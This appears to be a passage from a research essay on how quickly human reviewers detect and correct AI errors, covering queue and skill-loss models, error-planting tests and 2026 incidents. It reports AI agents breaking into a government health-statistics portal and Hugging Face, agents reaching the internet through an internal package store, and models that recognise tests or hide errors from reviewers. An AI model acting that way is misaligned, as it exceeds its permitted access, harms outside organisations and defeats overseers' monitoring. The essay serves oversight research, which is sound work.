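Suppose a team can check 100 items a day, however many are waiting. If 80 arrive each day, the team can work through 20 items of backlog a day, so a burst of 100 extra items clears in 5 days. If 95 arrive, the same burst takes 20 days, and if 99 arrive, it takes 100 days. The recovery time grows without limit as the daily volume approaches the team's capacity, just as it does near a tipping point.

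Variation from day to day has a similar effect. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random and one reviewer checks 100 a day on average. If *a* items arrive per day on average, the average number in the queue is *a*/(100 − *a*), which is 4 at 80 arrivals a day, 19 at 95 and 99 at 99. As arrivals approach 100 a day, the backlog would get larger and change more slowly, so its variance and autocorrelation would both rise.

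But the backlog has no hysteresis. It may take a long time to clear, but it starts to shrink once arrivals fall below 100 a day, the same level above which it began to grow. For example, if arrivals rise to 105 a day for 60 days, they leave a backlog of 300, which clears in another 60 days if arrivals then fall to 95. In Lake Veluwe, by contrast, phosphorus had to fall to half the concentration at which the plants had vanished before they recovered.

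A manager of such a team has little need for an early warning signal, because they can compare how much work arrives with how much the team can review. Slow recovery would still be a useful signal if nobody knew the team's capacity, which is likely when some items take a minute to review and others take a day.

### Reviewers who slow down under load

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models teams whose capacity depends on how much work is waiting. It starts from the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The KLM crew had to deal with a diversion, a drifting cloud, narrow runways, garbled messages from the control tower and strict limits on their working hours, none of which was particularly unusual. As the interruptions piled up, the crew noticed less and communicated less clearly, and the captain began take-off without clearance.

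In the model, interruptions wait in a pile until someone resolves them. Stress is the speed needed to clear the pile within a minute, divided by the team's normal speed of 10 interruptions a minute. The model assumes that moderate stress makes people work faster and severe stress makes them slower, an inverted U known as the Yerkes–Dodson law. Up to the peak of this curve, a bigger pile makes the team faster, which shrinks the pile, but past the peak it makes the team slower, so the pile grows further.

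The model therefore has a stable equilibrium on the rising side of the curve and an unstable one on the falling side. As the average number of interruptions goes up, the two equilibria move towards the peak and meet there in a fold. In one simulation, the team recovered after interruptions doubled for a minute, but collapsed after they rose by 120 per cent for a minute, even though conditions had returned to normal.

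Ongoing variation in the rate of interruptions can also cause collapse. Rudolph and Repenning ran the model twice with an average of 10 interruptions a minute. The team coped when the standard deviation was 1, but collapsed when it was 2. In a larger set of simulations, even the teams with the least variation survived for between 78 and 15,000 minutes, because many interruptions can arrive close together by chance at any time.

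Rudolph and Repenning did not calculate how recovery slows in their model. A toy version, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows it. Suppose a review team with a backlog of B items clears

B/(1 + (B/100)²)

items a day. With a small backlog, it clears nearly everything within a day or so. Its speed peaks at 50 items a day when the backlog is 100, and then falls. The backlog is in equilibrium when arrivals equal clearance, and the recovery rate is the steepness of the clearance curve at that point.

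| Arrivals per day | Usual backlog | Backlog at which control is lost | Burst needed to tip the team | Recovery time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 | 300 | 267 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 50 | 200 | 150 | 2.1 |
| 48 | 75 | 133 | 58 | 5.6 |
| 49.9 | 94 | 107 | 13 | 30 |

No equilibrium exists above 50 arrivals a day. As arrivals rise from 30 to 48 a day, the margin below that limit shrinks from 20 to 2, but the recovery time only quadruples. Meanwhile, the team's output rises from 30 to 48 items a day, so a manager who watches output would see the team's best results yet.

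The recovery times apply to small disturbances, and recovery from large ones takes much longer. At 48 arrivals a day, a burst of 55 items raises the backlog to 130, just below the point of no return, and the team needs about 35 days to bring it back to within 10 items of normal. A burst of 60 raises it to 135, just above that point. After a week, the two backlogs would be about 127 and 137, and a manager could hardly tell which one would keep growing. The larger one would take 34 days to reach 200, but only another 13 to reach 400.

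At a backlog of 400, the team clears only about 23 items a day. Arrivals would have to fall below that, less than half of what the team handled before, for the backlog to shrink. At 1,000, they would have to fall below 10, so the longer the manager waits, the larger the cut has to be. The alternative is to discard part of the backlog, which Rudolph and Repenning's model also supports. They describe an aircraft carrier whose crew, overloaded with faulty planes waiting to land, sent one to an airstrip on the mainland. That plane ran out of fuel and was lost, but both pilots ejected safely and the other planes landed.

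The model depends on assumptions that fit some kinds of AI oversight better than others. Critics dispute the Yerkes–Dodson law, which comes from experiments in which researchers gave mice electric shocks. Rudolph and Repenning reply that the curve holds for urgent tasks that people must finish within minutes or a few hours, and concede that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find it. A person watching an AI agent operate a live system might be doing that kind of urgent task, while someone with a week's worth of code to review is probably closer to the longer-term case.

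They also assume that a team discovers its own mistakes at once, so a badly handled interruption stays in the backlog. But a reviewer who misses an AI error usually doesn't know it, so the item leaves the backlog with the error uncorrected, and the backlog looks smaller than it should.

Their proposed warning is a backlog that keeps rising while the team first speeds up and then slows down, which means the team has passed the peak. Spotting this pattern doesn't require measuring recovery, and they offer it for others to test. In the toy version, the warning would also come late when arrivals rise slowly, because the team passes the peak just as the equilibrium vanishes.

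### When a team runs out of ways to compensate

Besides working faster, real teams can postpone less urgent work, borrow colleagues or stay late. These measures can keep results steady while the team's spare capacity shrinks. David Woods calls the failure that follows decompensation, a term also used in medicine for an organ that can no longer make up for its own weakness. A system decompensates when it uses up its capacity to respond while problems keep spreading, and its adaptations become too slow to keep pace. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* traces the idea to Woods's 2011 work with Matthieu Branlat.

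Decompensation is a description of how teams fail, based on case studies. It has no equation or threshold, but it does suggest something different to measure. Woods recommends comparing a team's remaining capacity with what current and coming demands will need. In the toy model, this reserve is the burst the team could still absorb, which falls from 267 items to 58 as arrivals rise from 30 to 48 a day. Recovery time is an indirect sign of this reserve, so the manager of a real team might learn more by asking who is still available to help and what other work can wait.

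People who compensate well for a system's problems also make it look safer than it is. Woods argues that organisations easily overlook this effort and then cut the resources that make it possible. For example, a reviewer who quietly works evenings keeps the correction time short until she stops.

### Reviewers who lose their skill

A team may also lose the ability to judge the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modelled how human skill, H, changes with the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. Both run from 0 to 1:

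dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

The first equation is based on three assumptions: people need some skill to learn more, they learn only from the tasks they do themselves, and they forget what they delegate. The small number ε lets someone with no skill begin learning again. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and when others delegate too. K is 1 when the AI matches an expert.

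This creates a strong reinforcing feedback, because people who delegate lose skill, and people with less skill have more reason to delegate. Having full skill and delegating nothing is stable as long as K is below 1. Having no skill and delegating everything is stable at any K, so a weaker AI would not bring the skill back. Somebody would have to take the AI away, or at least require people to work without it.

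Park and colleagues put the critical AI capability, K, at about 0.85, based on simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps, with some randomness in each person's learning and delegation. Average skill at the end stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. With other settings, the threshold moved between about 0.82 and 0.92. In the equations, however, the skilled state loses its stability only at K = 1.

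Park and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to noise, which pushes people across the boundary before the skilled state disappears. The starting point probably also matters. With the paper's standard settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and K = 0.85, the unstable equilibrium lies at a skill of 0.94 and a delegation rate of 0.09. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and a delegation rate of about 0.1. From there, the equations lead to complete dependence even without noise. At the same K, highly skilled people who delegate very little would keep their skill.

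The paper suggests watching for critical slowing down in measures of skill, but its equations imply that delegation is the better measure. Near the skilled state, someone whose skill alone has slipped recovers it in about 20 time steps, however capable the AI is. After a brief increase in delegation, the recovery time is 1/(γ(1 − K)), which is 4 steps at K = 0.5, 13 at 0.85 and 40 at 0.95. A manager looking for a warning would do better to track how quickly people go back to doing their own checking after a busy week in which they relied on AI.

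The claim that the loss is practically permanent is also overstated. Park and colleagues say that people with no skill need about 2,000 time steps to reach half of full skill once the AI is removed. Their equation gives about 92, and one of their tests gives a recovery time of 78 with the same ε. Losing half of one's skill under full delegation takes about 23 steps, so relearning it takes roughly four times as long.

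There is better evidence that skills fade than that they collapse. Park and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After 12 weeks of working with AI, their rate of detecting one kind of growth without AI had fallen by 21 per cent. Their task is close to that of someone reviewing AI work, but a single decline fits a gradual loss just as well as a tipping point. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

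Their way of measuring K adds to the doubt. They compare the test scores of AI systems and human experts, and calculate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had already reached 0.86. If the threshold applied directly to professional work, many professions would have passed it more than three years ago.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the changes become part of the product.

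| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The fixed-capacity model fits these figures best. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39), only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If load had slowed reviewers as Rudolph and Repenning's model assumes, commented reviews per person should have fallen at some point. However, this count includes both careful and cursory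 comments, so reviewers could have examined each change less thoroughly without lowering it.

The company sent more and more work around its human reviewers, first by adding AI reviewers and later by approving some changes automatically, instead of letting the queue grow until something broke. Any measure based on the queue can then look healthy. If a team approves everything older than two days without reading it, its queue recovers from any burst within two days, no matter how little the reviewers check.

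After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to completion than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues also report that the queue for reviews with comments never returned to its earlier speed. This isn't evidence of hysteresis, because the volume kept rising, and the company would have had to reduce it again to find out whether the old speed would come back.

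The company is also an unusually favourable case, since it did not limit spending on AI tools, and it did not assign the tools to developers at random. But its solution does not seem unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that output had risen while human review comments per line of code had fallen. The rate was far lower for accounts that automated agents use. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the added code was simpler, so this finding alone doesn't show that review got worse.

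There are also hints of skill loss. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Neither source shows a threshold, and the study of 802 developers did not test skill.

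### Errors that lead to more errors

When reviewers check a smaller share of the work, quality may decline in proportion. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, works this out for an AI whose output is right 55 per cent of the time and reviewers who correct 65 per cent of the errors in whatever they check. If they check everything, 84 per cent of the final output is correct. If they check half, it is 70 per cent. To keep it at 80 per cent, they must check at least 85 per cent of the items. This minimum depends on the chosen standard and is not a tipping point, since quality declines at the same rate below it.

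Azevedo also describes how review can hide how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right two thirds of the time and reviewers correct 70 per cent of its errors, the final output is 90 per cent correct. A manager who sees only the final output may conclude that the AI needs less supervision. This could start a reinforcing feedback, but only if the manager cuts review as a result.

Unresolved errors could create a more direct feedback if AI systems build on them. Yan and colleagues give the example of an agent that misreads a failed test, edits the wrong file and is then misled by the result. Suppose that each unresolved error in a body of code causes g new ones a week, and that people put an error right after an average of T weeks. A burst of errors then shrinks at the rate

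k = 1/T − g.

If g is 0.1, a correction time T of 2 weeks gives the stock of errors a recovery time of 2.5 weeks. The recovery time rises to 10 weeks when the correction time is 5 weeks, and to 90 weeks when it is 9. At a correction time of 10 weeks, each error causes one more before anyone fixes it, and the stock no longer shrinks. A longer correction time is therefore a cause of the collapse as well as a sign of it. There is no hysteresis as long as g and T do not depend on the number of errors, since bringing the correction time back below 10 weeks would make the stock shrink again. But if a larger stock also made each error slower to fix, the system could have a fold.

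The value of g is invented, and nobody seems to have measured it for a real project. Yan and colleagues found their clustering within single sessions and runs. They assume, without testing it, that human checking weakens the link between one error and the next. They also cite a study in which false statements faded as they passed from one AI agent to another. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. That is some evidence against fast feedback of this kind, but two weeks is too short to detect feedback that takes months.

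## How to measure the speed at which people correct AI errors

Testing any of these models on a real team requires knowing how long errors remain in its work, which takes several separate measurements.

### What to time

Suppose an AI agent enters a wrong exchange rate in a company's accounts on 1 March. An accountant notices on 9 March and corrects the last affected invoice on 12 March. The detection latency is 8 days and the repair time is 3 days, which makes the correction time 11 days. If nobody ever notices, the error has no detection latency, so any average leaves it out.

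Detection slows when reviewers read less closely, and repair slows when the people who could fix the problem are busy or hear about it late. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system to fix a routine bug, causing a 13-hour outage. Users notice an outage quickly, so most of those 13 hours were probably repair time.

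The theory of slow recovery concerns the stock of unresolved errors, and how long it takes to return to its usual size after a burst. Where errors cause further errors, a longer average correction time directly slows that recovery. Where reviewers slow down under load, the average is a poor guide. In the toy review team of the previous section, an item waits on average for the backlog divided by the daily arrivals:

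| Arrivals per day | Average wait of an item (days) | Recovery time of the backlog (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 48 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 49.9 | 1.9 | 30 |

Close to collapse, the average item waits less than twice as long as in the safest case, but the backlog takes about twenty times as long to recover. The theory is about how quickly a system recovers, so an observer should also measure that directly, by counting the days it takes for waiting times to return to normal after a busy week.

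Errors that nobody finds need a separate count because recovery time doesn't measure them. If reviewers never find 10 of the errors in a burst of 100, the number of uncorrected errors stays 10 higher until somebody happens to replace the work that contains them.

### Why naturally occurring errors mislead

Averaging the latencies of the errors people have found leaves out the errors they haven't found yet, and more of these are missing from recent months than from older ones.

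Suppose people take 60 days on average to find an error, and this never changes. Of the errors that AI made 30 days ago, they will have found about 39 per cent, after an average of 14 days. Of the errors from 180 days ago, they will have found 95 per cent, after an average of 51 days. If a manager plots the average time taken to find errors against the month the errors were made, the team will seem to be getting steadily faster, although its speed hasn't changed.

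Grouping errors by the month of discovery avoids this but creates another distortion. A team that starts searching its old records will find old errors, so its average latency jumps even though its detection has improved. OpenAI found its agent's June break-in at an Australian government website this way, in a later review of billions of runs.

The mix of errors also changes when the AI does, which can raise the average time to find an error even if reviewers are as quick as before at finding each kind. Suppose they find a careless slip in 1 day and a subtle mistake in 10. If a new model raises the share of subtle mistakes from 20 to 60 per cent, the average rises from 2.8 days to 6.4. An AI that hides its errors would have a similar effect.

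Often nobody knows when an error occurred. Yan and colleagues assume in their model that a supervisor sees each error promptly, but concede that errors in their recorded coding sessions may have occurred before anyone could detect them. They expect that delays in detection would let errors accumulate before a person takes over, making continuous supervision more valuable than stepping in after trouble starts.

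### Planting errors

An error deliberately planted in an AI's work is the closest equivalent to the weak pulses that Meisel and colleagues gave neurons. The observer knows exactly when the error was planted and how hard it is to spot, and can plant an equally hard one next month. In a version of this method, airport security software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

For AI work, someone outside the review team could write a set of errors of fixed kinds and difficulty, modelled on real AI mistakes. A program would insert them into AI output at random moments but at a steady average rate, so that reviewers can't predict them, and log the time of each. When a reviewer reports one, the program would log that time too and tell the reviewer that the error was planted. It would remove any planted errors that reviewers haven't reported by the end of the follow-up period, or before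 the work goes into use if that comes sooner. Reviewers may know that some errors are planted, as long as they can't tell which ones.

The errors have to be planted in the AI's work when it is delivered, before anyone decides what to review. At the company that doubled its output, more and more code changes went without any human review. Planting errors across all changes, rather than only in those that reached a reviewer, would have revealed this, because people can't find errors in changes they never open.

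An observer can measure detection latency by planting errors in the work and timing how long reviewers take to find them. To measure repair time as well, the observer would have to let reviewers fix some of the errors in a copy of the work before revealing that they were planted.

Recent studies that planted errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers can help in choosing which errors to plant when testing human reviewers. They can't predict how fast a human team would work, because they count the errors software finds and don't measure how long people take. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted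 information instead of inserting a mistake. A set of planted errors for AI-written code should therefore include omissions, such as a missing security check.

Ten errors in one paper is a lot, and a human reviewer who found three on the first page would suspect a test and read the rest more carefully. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) kept the density lower by making four versions of each paper, one clean and three with four errors each. Each type of error appeared once at each of three levels (subtle, clear and blatant). The levels are comparable only within a type, so a subtle mistake in the mathematics may be harder to find than a subtle mistake in a citation. Someone tracking a team over time should likewise compare errors of the same type and level, and keep the proportions of each constant.

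The clean copies make it possible to measure false positives, which Litvak did not do. A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error but also waste other people's time on false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested detection and false alarms separately. It planted 90 mistakes in 15 AI papers to see how many an automated checker would find, and had people check every problem the checker reported in 60 ordinary papers.

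Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model wrote contradictions and inserted them into papers, and human raters judged 50 of them. They rated 34 per cent as not fitting the surrounding sentences, but only 8 per cent as obviously AI-generated. Some planted errors may also turn out not to be errors. In *Tampered ML* (2026), people chose the sounder of two experiment designs, one original and one tampered with, before learning what the flaw was and judging whether it was fair and consequential. An organisation could run the same check with experienced staff who don't review that work.

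Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise but takes more of reviewers' time. If finding and reporting one takes 20 minutes, 40 errors a month take up to 13 hours, which adds to the load on a team already near its limit. Precision also depends on how many of the errors reviewers find, so their difficulty matters too. If the errors are so subtle that reviewers find only 4 of 40, the margin of error is about 50 per cent. If the errors are blatant, reviewers may go on catching them within the hour while getting worse at catching subtle ones.

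The follow-up time has to stay the same from month to month. Suppose half the planted errors are easy, taking 1 day on average to find, and half are hard, taking 20. After 7 days, the usual estimate (the total days all the errors have spent in the work, divided by the number found) gives a mean of 5.3 days. After 30 days it gives 9.3 days for the same reviewers and errors, because by then they have found many more of the hard ones. Reporting easy and hard errors separately largely removes this problem. A longer follow-up catches more errors, but it delays the result and leaves unfound errors in real work for longer.

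The test errors need replacing over time, because reviewers learn to recognise them and they stop resembling the mistakes current AI systems make. It is safer to replace perhaps a quarter of the set at a time, because if the whole set changed at once, a slowdown could mean only that the new errors are harder. Running old and new errors side by side for a month or two shows how much harder or easier the new ones are. Even a fresh set is a substitute for real errors, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how the errors in that test compare with those in real papers.

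### Forty planted errors a month

Suppose an observer plants 40 errors each month and follows each one for 7 days. Reviewers find 36 in the first month and 28 in the sixth. The average time taken to find these errors rises from about 2.3 days to 2.8, but this understates the slowdown because it leaves out the errors that nobody finds within the week, which rise from 4 to 12.

To include the missed errors, the observer adds up the days that all 40 errors spent in the work, counting 7 days for each missed one, and divides by the number found. The mean time to find an error nearly doubled, from 109/36, or 3.0 days, in the first month to 163/28, or 5.8 days, in the sixth.

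The calculation assumes a constant rate of discovery h, so an error that hasn't yet been found is as likely to be found on the sixth day as on the first. The share found after t days is then 1 − exp(−ht), and the mean time to find an error is 1/h. If 90 per cent of errors are found within 7 days, h is ln(10)/7, or 0.33 per day. If 70 per cent are found in that time, h is 0.17 per day.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
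|---|---|---|
| Errors found within 7 days | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Average latency of the errors found (days) | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Mean time to find an error (days) | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 95 per cent range of the mean (days) | 2.2–4.2 | 4.0–8.4 |

The ranges come from a rule of thumb that the relative standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the number of errors found. This gives 17 per cent in the first month and 19 per cent in the sixth. The ratio of the two means is 1.9, with a range from 1.2 to 3.1, so the reviewers have probably slowed, but the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. For a slowdown of a quarter to reach two standard errors, the observer would need about 160 found errors in each month.

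The true uncertainty is larger because the detections are not independent. If one person usually finds half of the errors and is on holiday in the sixth month, the estimate shifts. The four months in between help, because a slowdown that builds up month by month is harder to attribute to one holiday. Testing such a series for a trend raises the same problems as it does with autocorrelation.

The assumption of a constant rate can fail when some work never reaches reviewers. Perhaps reviewers in the sixth month are as quick as ever at the work they open, but 22 per cent of the work now bypasses them. They would still find 28 errors in a week, the same number as slower reviewers who see all the work. Only a longer follow-up can distinguish the two explanations. After 14 days, the slower reviewers would have found about 36 errors, and the reviewers who never see part of the work would have found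 about 31. More reviewers might make up for slow reviewing, but they would not find the errors that bypass review unless somebody also changed which work reaches them.

### What the 2026 incidents show

Most public data on natural errors come from incidents. The best-documented one involves the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

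| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |

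Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day before the email, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the access happened in June, during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for the company's response.

The detection latency was at most 54 days if it ends with OpenAI's discovery, or 84 days if it ends when the agency learned of the problem. The 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email count as repair time by definition, but during that time the people who could take the portal offline did not know about the problem. OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agency accounted for under six days of the delay, which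 included a weekend and almost 36 hours when the email sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day. The full correction took longer than 88 days, because the agency was still setting up a team to fix the code three days after the shutdown.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, has several possible latencies. OpenAI's agents ran code on its servers between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. The latency from the start of the intrusion to its detection is therefore 8 days. But *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, begins on 7 May, when OpenAI started training an experimental model. The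 next day an agent discovered that it could write files into Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages, and others began to use the store as a message board. On 26 May agents used it to reach the internet, and on 4 July they overloaded it and caused an outage. The technical report that OpenAI published in August also dates the messages to May and the outage to early July.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team at OpenAI noticed the internet access around the time it began. Counting from 26 May, the latency is therefore a few days if that sighting counts as detection, and 54 days if detection means 19 July. OpenAI has conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response. Hugging Face had also noticed the attack independently. Willison writes that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials,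 it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because somebody had used them in the attack.

The dates are vaguer for the breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. Anthropic must have found the breaches before disclosing them, so the detection latency was at most three to four months and could have been much shorter. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI all reported such incidents months after they happened.

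The latencies of OpenAI's first internet access in May (a few days), its June break-in (54 days) and its July break-in (8 days) are not evidence of a trend. The agents did different things in different places, and people discovered the incidents in different ways. The cases aren't independent either, since OpenAI found the June break-in during a review of old runs after the July one. Even three comparable latencies that rose each time would be weak evidence of a slowdown, because three numbers fall in rising order by chance one time in six. The public also knows only about incidents that someone found and disclosed.

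### Who publishes a regular series

Nobody seems to regularly publish how long it takes to detect or correct AI errors. The nearest thing is the scheme in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which the company launched on 16 September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Any employee can flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. Cases that affect outsiders, like the Medicare one, go on the slow track.

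These targets govern how fast OpenAI publishes what it already knows, so it could meet all of them while its detection got slower. OpenAI also says the reports don't reflect how often such behaviour occurs, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, each report will explain how the company discovered the problem. If the reports also gave the dates of occurrence and discovery, they would provide a rough time series of how long detection takes.

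OpenAI says the first six reports cover behaviour it observed in the last six months, but The Indian Express dates one of the incidents, in which a model uploaded a file in order to cite it, to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice. Otherwise one of the descriptions is imprecise, and a reader can't tell which.

Bollinger and colleagues list public databases of AI incidents, and an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that has documented hundreds of cases from conversations users shared. These sources track what AI systems do, as does the warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. The scale runs from level 0, with no signs of trouble, to level 5, and covers seven kinds of AI behaviour, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. People's ability to correct errors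 is a factor only at level 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed warned that as agents prove useful, people check their output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. Such counts would miss this. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that detecting it means monitoring how people respond to an agent, which they say no existing technical framework does.

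## Where the comparison fails for human oversight of AI

Watching for slow recovery doesn't require a model of the system being overseen. Van Beers and colleagues detected damage in drones from rotor speeds alone, and their later forecaster predicted 90 of 91 losses of control. Nobody can write down equations for a large AI system or the company that runs it, so a method that works without them has an advantage.

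Team researchers also treat slow recovery as a bad sign, as Woods does in his account of decompensation. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of people who flew simulated drone missions with a pilot they believed was an AI agent. The pilot was really a trained experimenter, who could make the "agent" fail on cue. The researchers tracked 39 indicators of crew and aircraft activity every second, and timed how each team reorganised its work after a failure. In two experiments, this timing correlated with how efficiently the team photographed its targets and how its efficiency changed from the failed target to the next, but less consistently with the overall mission score. These results compare different teams, so they don't show whether a team's recovery slows as it nears collapse.

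*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a similar measurement for AI companies. It uses "handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, in which companies hand over the work, then its review, and finally the decisions about what to research and release. The report calls for companies to report how long staff take to review and fix problems that automated monitors flag. The total has three parts: the delay from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, these took 15 minutes, 3 minutes and 2.5 hours, so the last part took almost 90 per cent of the time.

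If a surge of flags makes the backlog of unreviewed flags grow, Pistillo and colleagues would treat it as an alarm bell for governments. Suppose an incident produces 5,000 flags and staff can review 50 a week, roughly the number of agent transcripts people at Anthropic read each week. The backlog would take nearly two years to clear. This delay comes from fixed review capacity, so the alarm could be worth heeding even if human review has no tipping point.

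Slow recovery is a symptom of only one of the ways teams fail. Woods and Branlat describe two others in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*. Groups may work at cross-purposes, as when a safety team clears its flags promptly while a product team doubles the number of agents. People may also rely on outdated methods, as when reviewers quickly find the kinds of mistakes AI made last year but overlook new ones. Correction times could look healthy in both cases.

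### Errors that adapt to the reviewers

The theory assumes that shocks are small and arrive at random, like storms over a lake, but AI errors may not fit that assumption. If developers train a system on what reviewers approve, training removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors a month, of which reviewers catch 80, and each round of training halves the number of catchable errors. After one round, reviewers catch 40 of 60 errors, and after two, 20 of 40. The share they miss has risen from 20 to 50 per cent, although the reviewers are as good as ever. The errors they catch take as long to find as before, so correction times stay flat. The total has fallen, which is progress, but a manager can't see the 20 errors that reviewers still miss.

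A system that deliberately hid its errors would be even harder to oversee. Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. A deceptive system could choose when and where to act, so a team that recovers quickly from ordinary mistakes might still be unprepared for it.

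Planted errors avoid part of this problem because the observer chooses them. If reviewers take twice as long to find errors of the same difficulty, they have slowed down, whatever the AI is doing. Such tests have precedents. American clinical laboratories, for example, must process patients' samples alongside others whose results the testers already know. Apollo Research has planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who work behind those monitors.

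Good results on planted errors show only that reviewers catch errors of those kinds. An organisation can model planted errors on real AI mistakes, but only on mistakes that somebody has found. The objection therefore holds against using correction times to judge how safe the AI's own work is. It is much weaker against using them to tell whether reviewers are getting slower.

### Conditions that change too fast

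The method depends on conditions changing slowly and steadily, but people are handing work to AI quickly. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led less than 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. According to work cited by Pistillo and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months.

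At 36 found errors a month, detecting a 25% slowdown in reviewers takes almost nine months. The tasks that AI can complete would grow more than fourfold in that time.

The change also comes in jumps. Anthropic alone released new models in several months of 2026, including February, April, June and November. At 40 items a day, the toy review team that slows down when its backlog gets too large recovers from a small burst in about 2 days, which would not cause concern. If a new model raises the volume by 30 per cent, to 52 items a day, the team has no equilibrium left, and its backlog climbs from 50 to 200 in about five weeks. The recovery time doesn't rise gradually beforehand, because the team goes from safe to unsafe in one step.

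Jumps may make it easier to measure the effect of each release, but that wouldn't justify forecasts, because the effect of one release doesn't show how large the next will be. If conditions are steadier between releases, an observer can compare the team before and after each one, much as van Beers and colleagues compared drones with different amounts of damage. Planting 40 errors a month for two months would give about 72 found errors, enough to detect that reviewers take 40 per cent longer.

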